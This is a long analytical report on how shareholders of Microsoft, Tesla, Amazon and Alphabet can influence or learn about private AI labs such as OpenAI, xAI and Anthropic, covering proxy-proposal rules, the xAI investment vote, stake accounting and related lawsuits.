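| Publish the terms of our agreements with OpenAI on consent rights, information and safety, as far as confidentiality allows | Fair | Probably a good deal of it |
| Report each year on how directors oversee the OpenAI stake and what safety information they receive | Good | All of it |
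| Provide new capital or computing power to OpenAI only if it accepts independent testing before releases | Poor | A refusal to sign new deals, but not OpenAI's consent |
| Apply our own safety standards to the OpenAI models we sell, and report any exceptions | Fair | All of it in Copilot, less certainly on Azure |
| Report how we vote our OpenAI shares and use our consent rights | Fair | All of it, but there may be little to report |
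| Sell our stake in OpenAI within three years | Poor to fair | A gradual sale, if it can find buyers |

**Publishing the agreement.** Microsoft has already published the main commercial terms, so it would have to argue that the rest are confidential or too detailed for shareholders to vote on. OpenAI might need to consent to publication, so the draft allows for confidentiality. When Anthropic listed, it published its agreements with Amazon and Google with the sensitive numbers blacked out, so Microsoft couldn't easily argue that such contracts must stay entirely secret. The fund could learn, for example, whether the joint safety board that Microsoft described in 2023 still exists and whether it can block a release. OpenAI will probably have to file its most important contracts when it lists. If so, the proposal would mainly make this information public sooner.

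A request for a report on board oversight concerns Microsoft's own directors, so Microsoft can't say that it lacks the power to act. The Walmart decision creates some risk, but supervising an investment this large is further from ordinary business than choosing what a shop stocks. The greater danger is that Microsoft would publish a few pages saying that its board takes AI safety seriously, so the fund could ask which committee is responsible, how often it discussed OpenAI that year, and whether anyone tells it what Microsoft's engineers learn about unreleased models. Microsoft might also reply that it already publishes enough, since a company can exclude a proposal that it has substantially implemented.

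**Setting conditions for new support.** If Microsoft agreed to put safety conditions on new support, this could affect OpenAI more directly than any of the other requests except perhaps a sale. But Microsoft couldn't add a condition to the $250 billion of cloud services that OpenAI has already agreed to buy unless OpenAI consented, and if it insisted on one in new deals, OpenAI could buy from someone else. A cloud company's terms for its customers are also close to the centre of its ordinary business, so the fund would have a better chance of getting a vote if it asked Microsoft to report on whether such conditions would be practical. Microsoft could then write the report without changing its terms.

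**Applying Microsoft's own standards.** Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) describes how the company assesses its most capable models for dangerous abilities. The fund could ask whether an OpenAI model must meet the same standards before Microsoft puts it into Copilot. Microsoft could enforce those standards in Copilot without OpenAI's permission, but it has less freedom on Azure. To weaken the Walmart objection, the fund should ask for a general policy and a list of exceptions rather than tell Microsoft which models to sell. *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (Investor Advocates for Social Justice, 2026) describes a comparable request in Microsoft's 2026 voting papers, for a report on how well the company's human rights checks detect misuse by customers.

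Shareholders may ask Microsoft to disclose how it votes its OpenAI shares. US mutual funds must publish their votes, but ordinary companies like Microsoft don't have to. Microsoft could easily provide the information, subject to any confidentiality terms, but OpenAI's ordinary shareholders don't elect directors, so several years might pass without an important vote. The most useful question is what Microsoft would do if other investors tried to remove a director, because they would probably need its support to reach two-thirds. Amazon and Alphabet would usually have almost nothing to report, because their shares in Anthropic are non-voting.

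**Selling the stake.** Microsoft has the power to try to sell its OpenAI stake, but it could well exclude a shareholder proposal asking it to do so as ordinary business, because managers normally decide which investments to buy and sell. The stake would also be extremely difficult to sell. If Microsoft owns about 23% of OpenAI, its stake is worth nearly $290 billion at the lab's latest valuation, more than three times what Anthropic raised in its record IPO. Microsoft may also need OpenAI's permission to transfer shares while the lab remains private.

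Selling its stake would protect Microsoft's shareholders if OpenAI later collapsed, but it probably wouldn't make OpenAI safer. The money would go to Microsoft, so OpenAI would have as much to spend as before, and the new owners might care less about safety. However, trying to sell quickly might lower the price at which OpenAI could raise money, so OpenAI would have some reason to listen to Microsoft's concerns before a sale.

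The fund can make only one of these proposals at a meeting, though other shareholders could bring the rest. Its best choice is probably to request a report on how Microsoft's board oversees the whole relationship with OpenAI. SEC staff have generally treated several requests on one subject as a single proposal, so the report could also cover Microsoft's use of its votes and any exceptions to its safety standards. The fund would be asking only about things Microsoft controls. It might still learn very little about OpenAI, and it couldn't use the vote to make Microsoft act on the report's findings.

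### Who decides now

For decades, SEC staff settled most disputes over these filters informally. A company that wanted to exclude a proposal asked the staff whether they agreed, and both sides generally accepted the answer. *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026) reports that the staff stopped answering most of these requests on 17 November 2025, citing a long government shutdown and a backlog of other filings.

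In August 2025, Microsoft asked SEC staff to support its exclusion of a proposal from the activist John Chevedden, who wanted an independent director to chair the board instead of Nadella. The SEC hadn't replied by the time the government shut down on 1 October, and three weeks later Microsoft released its voting papers without the proposal. At the time, Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft in Rare Move Skips SEC Input to Bar Investor Plan* (2025) described this as a rare step.

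During the 2026 season, a company could still get a letter saying the staff didn't object if it declared it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal. The staff didn't check whether this was true. On 14 August 2026, they stopped sending these letters too.

Companies still have to give the SEC and the shareholder their reasons for excluding a proposal at least 80 days before they file their final proxy materials. A shareholder who disagrees then has about eleven weeks to negotiate or go to court. Six shareholders went to court in the 2026 season.

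SEC chairman Paul Atkins regards the change as a success. He says companies excluded proposals at about the same rate as before and that he won't bring the old system back, according to Katz, Tetelbaum and Braswell (2026), in *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. He also cites the small number of lawsuits as a point in its favour. But shareholders with a few thousand dollars of stock can rarely afford to sue a company like Microsoft, so many may have given up even if they had a good case. Proposals about stakes in AI labs could fare worse than most, because they raise questions that past rulings may not answer clearly, such as how to value a private lab for the 5% test.

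### What would remain under state law

If the SEC rescinds the rule, as it has proposed, the filters will end too. As You Sow (2026), a group that files many environmental and social proposals, warned that shareholders would then depend on each company to voluntarily set up its own process.

State law would still generally let shareholders elect directors, nominate their own candidates and vote against the existing ones. They could also raise a proposal at the meeting if they followed the company's advance notice rules. But most shareholders vote before the meeting, so the fund would have to pay to send them its own voting papers, which would be very expensive at a company with as many shareholders as Microsoft. If it didn't, the other changes the SEC has proposed might let Microsoft's managers vote many of the absent shareholders' shares against the proposal.

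Shareholders can often change a company's bylaws too, and a valid bylaw is binding, unlike most shareholder proposals. Delaware's Supreme Court held in 2008 that shareholders can use bylaws to set procedures for the board, but can't use them to make directors breach their duties to the company. By that reasoning, a bylaw requiring Microsoft's board to review its OpenAI stake every year would be more likely to be upheld than one ordering directors to sell it. But Microsoft is incorporated in Washington, where courts don't have to follow Delaware's.

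In September 2026, Microsoft agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027, even if the SEC drops Rule 14a-8 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). The agreement settled a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, according to *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026). Conservative and religious investors both use the rule to question Microsoft about AI, so both would be worse off without it.

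Microsoft holds its annual meeting in December, so the promise probably covers only one meeting after this year's. Under the usual timetable, a fund that wanted a vote on OpenAI at that meeting would have to submit its proposal by about late June 2027.

The National Legal and Policy Center filed similar proposals at Procter & Gamble and at Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing power. If the SEC abolishes the rule, shareholders in Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia may need to get the same promise from those companies before they can ask about Anthropic or OpenAI in the voting papers.

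## Shareholder votes that touched a private lab

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders voted on whether the carmaker should invest in xAI, which was still private. This is the closest any known vote has come to putting a stake in a frontier lab before public-market investors. A 2024 proposal at Microsoft cited OpenAI as part of the problem it described. Other Microsoft proposals have dealt with the company's own AI and cloud business. They concern OpenAI only indirectly, because Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into Copilot and sells them on Azure.

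| Company and year | What the proposal asked for | Link to a private lab | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2025 | An investment in xAI | A vote on the stake itself | 53.6%, or 43.3% counting abstentions |
| Microsoft, 2024 | A report on how it obtains data for AI | Cited OpenAI | About 36% |
| Microsoft, 2023 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | By implication | About 21% |
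| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on data operations in human rights hotspots | By implication | 27.5% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on its human rights checks | By implication | 26.3% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on oversight of AI data use | By implication | 13.4% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on AI tools for oil and gas production | By implication | 8.8% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on censorship risks in generative AI | By implication | 0.7% |

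### Tesla's vote on xAI

Musk runs both Tesla and xAI. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX, another of his companies, had agreed to put $2 billion into xAI. Someone on X complained that Tesla should be able to invest too, out of fairness to its small shareholders. Musk replied that Tesla's shareholders would vote on it, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla Shareholders Will Vote on xAI Investment* (2025). He added that if the decision were his, Tesla would have invested "long ago".

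Several shareholders submitted proposals, and Tesla said it would include one in its proxy statement, as Benzinga's *Elon Musk's Tesla To Include Shareholder Proposal On xAI Investment In Proxy* reported. The one that went to a vote came from Stephen Hawk, a psychiatrist and longtime Tesla investor. Hawk asked the board to authorise an investment in xAI and left the size and form to the directors. PRI, a network of investors interested in responsible investment, has the full text in its database under *Board Authorization of an Investment in xA at Tesla MotorsI*.

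Hawk argued that Tesla already used xAI's chatbot, Grok, in its cars, and that a stake would give it better access to xAI's technology and staff and might also make money. The shareholders who backed his proposal wanted a share of xAI's profits. He didn't propose that Tesla seek a seat on xAI's board, information about safety tests or any other say in how the lab worked.

Boards usually tell shareholders to vote against outside proposals, but Tesla's board made no recommendation. Its chair, Robyn Denholm, said the board wanted to hear what shareholders thought. She also said Tesla's work on AI was "quite different" from xAI's, because xAI builds large language models and Tesla puts AI into physical products such as robots. According to the voting papers, the board would consider the result but make the final decision itself. An investment in xAI would probably be a related-party transaction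 (a deal between a company and one of its insiders), for which Tesla has a separate procedure.

Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, recommended voting against the proposal because it thought directors generally know more than shareholders and should make such decisions themselves. It didn't necessarily object to the investment.

That sensible default fits this case badly, because Musk was on both sides of the deal and he and his brother sat on Tesla's board. Tesla's procedure offers some protection, since its audit committee must approve any such deal and considers whether the terms are as good as an outsider would get. Even so, a company has more reason than usual to consult its shareholders when its chief executive wants it to buy part of his other company.

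### Did the proposal pass?

Tesla's shareholders cast 1.06 billion votes for the proposal and 916.3 million against, and more than 473 million abstained. The PRI reports that 53.61% voted in favour. But Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025), so support was about 43% and the proposal failed.

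The same votes would have passed the proposal at Microsoft, which ignores abstentions when it counts votes on shareholder proposals. Neither method is obviously wrong, since someone who abstains has neither agreed to the investment nor opposed it. Holders of more than twice as many shares abstained on the xAI proposal as on any other at the meeting. Some large investors may have agreed with Glass Lewis that the decision belonged to the board, or may not have wanted to take sides on a deal with Musk.

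The totals don't show how Musk himself voted, so the level of support among other shareholders is unclear. His trust held about 413 million Tesla shares at the end of 2025, according to an amendment to Tesla's annual report (Tesla (2026)). If he voted that many shares in favour, other shareholders cast about 647 million votes for the investment and 916 million against, so only 41% of their votes supported it. If he didn't vote, they favoured it by about 54% to 46%.

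Musk also held 96 million restricted shares at the time, which he has since forfeited. If those shares carried votes and he cast all his votes in favour, support among other shareholders falls to about 38%. If they carried votes, he also can't have abstained with his whole holding, because it was larger than the total number of abstentions. He could still have left his shares out of this vote.

Tesla's board could interpret the vote as showing either that more shareholders supported the investment than opposed it, or that shareholders had rejected it. The vote was only advisory, so the board was free to decide whether to invest.

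### How Tesla ended up owning part of SpaceX

On 16 January 2026, ten weeks after the vote, Tesla signed an agreement to invest about $2 billion in xAI. Shareholders learned of it on 28 January, when Tesla published its results. Mathews (2026), in *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk’s xAI*, counted it among several surprises Musk gave them that day.

Tesla said the investment would help it develop AI products for the physical world. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had also signed a framework agreement with xAI to evaluate possible joint projects, and noted that Musk had previously said Tesla didn't need xAI to build its AI products. Other Tesla shareholders had been suing Musk since June 2024, alleging that he breached his duties to Tesla by founding xAI.

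The agreement gave Tesla the right to buy preferred shares in xAI's parent company. SpaceX bought that company on 2 February, before Tesla had completed its investment, and under the merger terms Tesla's right became a right to buy SpaceX's Class A common stock. Tesla completed the investment on 12 March.

Within five months of voting on a stake in an AI lab, Tesla's shareholders indirectly owned part of SpaceX, which mostly made rockets and satellites. Press reports valued SpaceX at about $1.25 trillion after it bought xAI, so Tesla's $2 billion would have bought less than 0.2% of it. A fund that owned 5% of Tesla would have indirectly owned less than 0.01% of SpaceX. When SpaceX listed in June, the fund could buy its shares directly, so the original argument for investing through Tesla no longer applied.

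Tesla already had a larger connection with xAI as a supplier. It recognised about $430 million of revenue from xAI in 2025, mainly from sales of Megapacks, which are large batteries. Shareholders had no vote on those sales and wouldn't normally expect one.

It is hard to say whether the vote affected Tesla's decision to invest. Musk was in favour from the start, and the board was free to go ahead whatever the result. The vote was close, but a heavy defeat might have stopped the investment, since directors would have found it awkward to buy part of the chief executive's other company after most shareholders had voted against it.

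### The merger vote Tesla's shareholders may get

Tesla's shareholders may soon have a binding vote. Tesla and SpaceX are discussing a merger, and each board set up a special committee in October 2026 to consider it. Musk said then that a merger wasn't certain (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*). In quarterly filings the next month, Tesla said its committee was reviewing closer ties with SpaceX, possibly including a merger, and SpaceX said its committee hadn't reached a decision (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms*).

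The merger wasn't on the agenda when Tesla's shareholders met on 3 December. Denholm, who leads Tesla's committee, said the companies and their advisers were still working through questions about a deal and might not reach or complete one. EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026) reported that the questions at the meeting were about robots, driverless taxis and jobs.

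Tesla and SpaceX are considering an all-stock merger in which Tesla's shareholders would receive SpaceX shares. The combined company would be worth about $3.5 trillion, according to Sriram and Roy (2026) in *Tesla shareholders set to meet as SpaceX merger talks loom*. Holders of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares would have to approve the deal, so not voting would have the same effect as voting against it. SpaceX has said the deal would also need Musk's approval. Musk says he has recused himself from the discussions.

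EconoTimes reports that at least 1.98 billion votes are needed, which implies that Tesla has about 3.96 billion shares. Musk can vote about 717 million of these if he has exercised the options listed in Tesla's filing. He may earn another 424 million under his 2025 pay package, and under an agreement with Tesla, the votes on those shares follow the votes on all other shares, including Musk's. Other shareholders own the remaining 2.8 billion.

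If Musk votes in favour, other shareholders would have to provide roughly 1 billion votes. That is a little over a third of the shares they own, but many of them won't vote. If turnout among them matches what it apparently was for the xAI proposal, about half of the votes they cast would have to be in favour. BlackRock and Vanguard together held about 419 million shares, according to Tesla's filing, so they could make the deal harder to pass but couldn't block it alone.

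The committees could make approval harder by also requiring a majority vote of the shares Musk doesn't own. Companies often do this when one person has interests on both sides, partly to protect themselves in court. No terms exist yet, so it's unclear whether Tesla will require this vote.

Most of the argument will probably be about the exchange ratio, the number of SpaceX shares that Tesla shareholders would get for each of their shares. If the ratio shifted $100 billion from Tesla's shareholders to SpaceX's, Musk would lose about $18 billion on his Tesla shares. He would still gain overall if he owned more than 18% of SpaceX, as press reports suggest he does. Lucinda Guthrie, who heads the deal intelligence firm Mergermarket, told Sriram and Roy that investors would look for a ratio that doesn't favour Musk.

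A merger vote would give Tesla's shareholders much more bargaining power than the xAI proposal did. A group of funds could, for example, tell Denholm's committee that they would support a merger only if SpaceX agreed to publish xAI's safety tests. The committee would have to take this seriously if the vote looked close. But funds that think the price is good would give up money by voting no over safety, and the committee's main job is to get a good deal for Tesla's shareholders. If the funds did block the merger, SpaceX would still own xAI and could run it as before.

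The shareholders would also give up influence by approving the deal. Other shareholders can outvote Musk at Tesla if enough of them agree, but he holds voting control at SpaceX.

At the 3 December meeting, shareholders also re-elected Denholm for a term ending in 2029, although Glass Lewis and its main competitor, Institutional Shareholder Services, had both recommended voting against her. The two firms opposed her partly because the board had failed to act on an earlier shareholder vote in favour of electing directors every year. Tesla called the recommendations "myopic" and misguided.

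### Microsoft's proposals

OpenAI came up more directly at Microsoft's 2024 meeting than in most of the company's other AI votes. The National Legal and Policy Center cited OpenAI to support a proposal asking Microsoft to report on the risks of using outside data improperly to develop its AI. About 36% of votes were in favour. If the proposal had passed and Microsoft had complied, shareholders might have learned what Microsoft checks before it uses OpenAI's models, but OpenAI wouldn't have had to change how it collects data.

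The 36% is striking because proposals from conservative groups like the Center often get very little support. Large fund managers seem to have judged this one by its content. They may have seen copyright lawsuits over training data as an ordinary financial risk that can worry shareholders of any politics.

A year earlier, the investment firm Arjuna Capital had asked Microsoft to report on the risk that generative AI would spread misinformation. Its proposal won about 21% of the vote. Shareholders have brought similar proposals at other companies. At Apple, a request for a report on the company's use of AI won more than a third of the vote in February 2024, four months before Apple announced that it would build ChatGPT into its products.

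Microsoft's board opposed all six shareholder proposals at the company's 2025 meeting, according to the *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025). None of their titles mentions OpenAI. The proposal closest to the previous year's request, on oversight of AI data use, got 13.4% of the vote. A change of wording or an extra disclosure by the company can greatly reduce support for a proposal, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that shareholders had stopped worrying about data.

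Shareholders gave the most support to two proposals on human rights. By Microsoft's count, 27.5% of votes were in favour of a report on its data operations in countries with serious human rights problems, and 26.3% were in favour of a report on whether its human rights checks work. A proposal about censorship in generative AI got 0.7%, and one about censorship and Microsoft's European security programme got 0.8%.

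Even when a proposal loses, its share of the vote affects whether shareholders can submit it again. Under Rule 14a-8, a company can usually exclude a repeat proposal for about three years if it got less than 5% of the vote the first time. The threshold rises to 15% after two votes and 25% after three or more. The human rights proposals met all three thresholds, while the censorship proposals got less than 5%.

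The proposal on human rights checks is the most likely to reach OpenAI's technology. It concerns whether customers, including armed forces, misuse Microsoft's AI and cloud services to commit abuses. Because Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on Azure, a thorough review would have to examine how customers use them, but it would probably not cover OpenAI's decision to release them.

The same proposal is on the agenda for Microsoft's next meeting, on 8 December 2026. The lead filer is the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order. It and its co-filers hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, compared with $80 million for the 2025 filers, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice. Microsoft was worth about $3.8 trillion in September 2025, so the 2025 filers owned roughly 0.002% of the company. Because Microsoft had to print their proposal, they won a quarter of the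 votes.

It is less clear what the investors gained from the vote. In June 2026, Microsoft published a summary of its review of the Israeli military's use of its cloud to store surveillance data on Palestinians. The review was a response to press reports, so the vote didn't prompt it. The investors complain that the summary doesn't explain how Microsoft investigated or whether anyone used the data to choose targets in Gaza, and that the improvements Microsoft promised have no deadlines. Reports that shareholders request about OpenAI could easily be just as vague.

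Microsoft's directors were easily re-elected despite opposing these proposals. About 1.34 billion votes supported the report on human rights checks, but only 337 million opposed Nadella, who was re-elected with 93%. Reid Hoffman, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, got 99%. Most shareholders who wanted the report evidently still wanted the same people running the company. That is reasonable if they think the business is doing well, but it means directors can turn down a popular request without much fear of losing their seats.

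### Votes at companies that founders control

A low percentage can hide strong support when founders hold many of the votes. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have just over half. If founders with 52% of the votes oppose a proposal and it gets 24% overall, half of the remaining 48% supported it. At Microsoft, where every share has one vote and no founder dominates, 24% would mean that about a quarter of the votes were in favour.

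When a company's founders have special voting rights, investors who campaign there often publish the level of support among shareholders who aren't insiders. Sister Susan Francois, one of the filers at Microsoft, says that 56% of these shareholders voted for a human rights assessment at the data company Palantir, whose founders have such rights. The proposal still needs the founders' support to pass, but a board that knows most of its outside shareholders disagree with it may worry about the share price or raising money later.

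Removing the founders' votes from a result requires knowing how they voted. In Tesla's vote on investing in xAI, removing them can turn a narrow majority in favor into a clear majority against. Campaigners tend to choose the version that suits them, so it helps to check which shareholders it leaves out.

### Writing to the lab itself

Investors can also approach a lab directly. Lightspeed, Iconiq and Amazon, which each already owned part of Anthropic, made their case privately to its executives during its dispute with the Pentagon. The public knows about this only because people involved talked to reporters.

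A pension fund can also send a letter to a lab in which it owns no shares, but it's in a weaker position if the lab ignores it. OpenAI, for example, has no public meeting where the fund could raise the issue again. At Microsoft, the fund could follow an unanswered letter with a shareholder proposal. The human rights investors have done something close to this, returning a year later with holdings almost four times as large.

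## What partners disclose, and how markets and courts respond

Microsoft's shareholders can learn some things about OpenAI without winning a vote, because Microsoft has to publish accounts that cover its stake. Investors who dislike what they read can sell their shares, refuse to lend or, if they think the company misled them, sue.

### How companies report a private stake

US companies often have to disclose a fact only if it is material. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the court held that withholding even a material fact breaks the main anti-fraud rule only if the omission makes something the company did say misleading. So if Microsoft learned that an OpenAI model had failed a safety test, it could often keep quiet, unless another rule required disclosure or the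 result contradicted Microsoft's own statements.

The accounting rules are more specific, and they depend on how much influence the partner has.

| Partner's influence over the lab | What its accounts show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The lab's revenue, costs and debts, combined with the partner's own | Alphabet and Google DeepMind |
| Significant influence | The partner's share of the lab's profit or loss (the equity method) | Microsoft and OpenAI |
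| Little influence | Gains or losses when the price of the lab's shares changes | Alphabet and Anthropic, before Anthropic listed |

SEC rules can require a partner to publish a lab's accounts. A partner that uses the equity method for its stake must generally include a summary of the lab's finances if the investment exceeds 10% on a test of significance, and the lab's full accounts if it exceeds 20%. One version of the test compares the partner's share of the lab's profit or loss with the partner's own pre-tax profit. OpenAI's effect on Microsoft was about 4% of Microsoft's pre-tax profit in each of the last two financial years, well below both thresholds. A partner with the same stake and a tenth of Microsoft's profits would probably have had to publish OpenAI's accounts.

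### What Microsoft reports about OpenAI

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June 2026, reports a stake of about 25% in OpenAI. Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it promised. During the year it recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including revenue-share payments, and at the end of the year OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion.

Microsoft published the last two figures because it accounts for its stake in OpenAI by the equity method, which makes OpenAI a related party under US accounting rules. Companies must disclose their dealings with related parties because the two sides may not have bargained as unrelated companies would.

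In one year, Microsoft recorded twice as much revenue from OpenAI as it had ever invested in the company. Most of what OpenAI pays Microsoft must therefore come from OpenAI's customers and other investors. Some critics of the AI boom say that technology companies are simply passing the same money back and forth, but that can't fully explain these payments. Still, Microsoft's sales depend partly on OpenAI's ability to keep raising money.

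OpenAI provided about 7% of Microsoft's revenue in fiscal 2026. In the following quarter it provided $10 billion, or about 11%, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Companies must disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of their annual revenue. Microsoft reported no such customer in fiscal 2026, but it will probably have to report one in fiscal 2027 if OpenAI keeps spending at this rate.

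Microsoft's AI business depends on OpenAI far more than the company as a whole does. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports an estimate that OpenAI accounts for about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue.

At the end of September OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That is about 66 days of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at the quarter's average rate, slightly longer than the 30 to 60 days Microsoft generally gives customers to pay. OpenAI may still be paying on time, because sales were growing quickly and so were probably concentrated near the end of the quarter, and revenue-share payments may follow a different timetable. The balance is still worth watching for shareholders who worry about OpenAI's finances, because it would probably rise if OpenAI ran short of cash.

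Microsoft used to disclose much less. In its fiscal 2025 report, it listed $4.7 billion of "other" expenses without disclosing how much came from OpenAI, an omission Tom's Hardware criticized in *Microsoft's OpenAI losses hidden as part of $4.7 billion 'other' expense*. The 2026 report gives the OpenAI figure for that year, a loss of $4.8 billion.

### What the report leaves out

The biggest gap in Microsoft's financial disclosures about OpenAI is profit. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, points out that Microsoft doesn't disclose its margin on this revenue. It also doesn't separate OpenAI's payments for computing power, which is expensive to supply, from its revenue-share payments, which cost Microsoft very little. Shareholders therefore can't tell whether the $24.1 billion is mostly profit or barely covers the cost of the data centres.

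Microsoft's future sales to OpenAI are also unclear. In January 2026, Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion in commercial sales it had contracted but not yet delivered. By June the total was $678 billion, but the note in the annual report that gives this figure doesn't include OpenAI's share.

Microsoft's balance sheet shows far less than its OpenAI stake is worth. Microsoft recorded all its equity-method investments, including OpenAI, at $12.0 billion. At the price investors paid in March, a 25% stake in OpenAI was worth about $213 billion. Under the equity method, Microsoft records what it paid, adjusted for its share of OpenAI's profits and losses, so most of the increase in OpenAI's market value does not appear. If the 5% test for shareholder proposals were applied to the value in the accounts, the stake alone would not be large enough to pass.

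The report contains very little about how Microsoft supervises OpenAI. In it, Microsoft warns investors that it has "limited ability to control or influence third parties" with which it has partnerships, so it may not gain as much from them as it expects. The report gives no safety test results and doesn't list Microsoft's consent rights at OpenAI. Deloitte, Microsoft's auditor, identified software licence revenue and taxes as the two matters that were especially hard to judge. Neither concerns the OpenAI stake, and an auditor wouldn't normally assess the safety of an AI model.

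### Amazon, Alphabet and Anthropic

Before Anthropic listed, Amazon and Alphabet told their shareholders even less about it than Microsoft now tells its own about OpenAI. Amazon named Anthropic in its results for the third quarter of 2025, which included a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on the investment. Alphabet reported an $8 billion gain in the first quarter of 2025 on its stake in a private company that it didn't name, and journalists worked out that this was probably Anthropic.

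Neither company published its revenue from Anthropic that year, although both sold it large amounts of computing power. This is probably because they held non-voting shares and didn't use the equity method, so Anthropic didn't automatically count as a related party. If so, a partner that accepts non-voting shares to avoid trouble with regulators may also disclose less to its own shareholders.

The two accounting methods can produce opposite results for similar labs. OpenAI and Anthropic both lost money in 2025 while their valuations rose sharply, but OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's profit, while Anthropic's rising valuation increased Amazon's. Microsoft has now reported both kinds of result, because its small stake in Anthropic brought it a gain of $3.2 billion in the June 2026 quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in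 annual revenue*.

None of these gains brought in cash. They mostly reflected what new investors had agreed to pay for the lab's shares, so a lower price in the next round could reverse them.

### Estimating OpenAI's loss from Microsoft's accounts

The equity method lets outsiders estimate a private lab's losses. If a partner owns a quarter of a lab and books a $1 billion loss, the lab presumably lost about $4 billion.

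Microsoft reported that its investment in OpenAI reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. Several news outlets, including Windows Central in *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*, divided this figure by Microsoft's 27% stake and concluded that OpenAI had lost about $11.5 billion in three months.

This calculation has two problems. Microsoft's stake fell to 27% only when OpenAI restructured in October, after the quarter had ended. Before that it was about 32.5%, according to Longport's *Microsoft's financial report leaked OpenAI's financial data*. The $3.1 billion is also what remained after the loss had reduced Microsoft's own taxes. The charge before tax was $4.1 billion, according to a summary by VectorShift, an AI company. The choice of numbers makes a big difference:

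| Charge used | Divided by 27% | Divided by 32.5% |
|---|---|---|
| $3.1 billion, after Microsoft's tax | $11.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| $4.1 billion, before Microsoft's tax | $15.2 billion | $12.6 billion |

The best of these estimates is probably $12.6 billion, because it uses the pre-tax charge and the stake Microsoft held at the time. heise online's *Microsoft quarterly report reveals double-digit billion loss at OpenAI* gives a similar figure of up to $12.1 billion. An analyst asked Microsoft whether the charge included anything besides its share of OpenAI's losses. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said it didn't, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter*.

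Even the $12.6 billion figure is rough. According to Microsoft's annual report, the company calculates how much it would receive if OpenAI closed and distributed its net assets at the values in its accounts, then records the change in that amount. If some investors have a right to be paid first, the result can differ considerably from OpenAI's loss multiplied by Microsoft's stake.

Suppose a lab loses $8 billion in a year, reducing its net assets from $40 billion to $32 billion. A partner with a 25% stake would have received $10 billion if the lab had closed at the start of the year. If the lab closed at the end of the year, the partner would still receive $9 billion, because it gets paid before some other investors. The partner therefore books a loss of $1 billion, and an outsider who divides this by 25% concludes that the lab lost $4 billion, half the true figure.

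The method fails completely in some quarters. OpenAI added $7.6 billion to Microsoft's net income in the last quarter of 2025. Dividing that by Microsoft's 27% stake would imply that OpenAI made a $28 billion profit, which is clearly wrong. Most of Microsoft's gain that year was a dilution gain from the restructuring. When new investors pay a high price for shares, an existing owner's percentage falls, but its smaller share of the enlarged company can be worth more on paper.

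In the quarter to September 2026, Microsoft reported a net gain of $207 million on OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). The net figure doesn't show whether OpenAI made a small profit or lost billions while Microsoft booked another dilution gain.

Even a good estimate of OpenAI's loss would leave out most of what a shareholder worried about safety wants to know. OpenAI could have lost $12.6 billion because it spent heavily on testing its models, or because it spent everything on making them more capable. The estimate also doesn't show how much cash OpenAI had left, which would help investors judge how badly it needed their money.

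### The lawsuit over Copilot and OpenAI

On 12 June 2026 a police and fire pension fund sued Microsoft and four of its executives, alleging that they misled investors (Romero, 2026, *Pension fund sues Microsoft, says it misled investors over Copilot AI*). The Michigan fund's case, *City of St. Clair Shores v. Microsoft* (Levine, 2026, *Microsoft AI Class Action Lawsuit*), is a class action on behalf of people who bought Microsoft shares between 1 May 2025 and 28 January 2026.

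*Class Action Lawsuit Filed* (2026), a notice from the law firm Levi & Korsinsky seeking clients, summarises the fund's claims. The fund alleges that Copilot was hard to use and losing customers to competitors, and that Microsoft's own flagship AI model ranked well below rival models in tests. It also alleges that Microsoft had to spend billions more to catch up and had to divert computing power from its profitable Azure business, and that executives hid all this from investors.

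OpenAI seems to play a smaller part in the suit. Okemwa (2026), in *Shareholders say Microsoft's AI story doesn't match reality as Azure's growth plateaus*, reports that the suit also accuses Microsoft of being too positive about its OpenAI partnership, but the law firm's list of allegations doesn't mention OpenAI. Another suit in federal court in Washington state focuses more on the partnership. According to Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*, the shareholder says Microsoft's leaders praised the partnership while the company fell behind other developers and broke copyright law to train its models.

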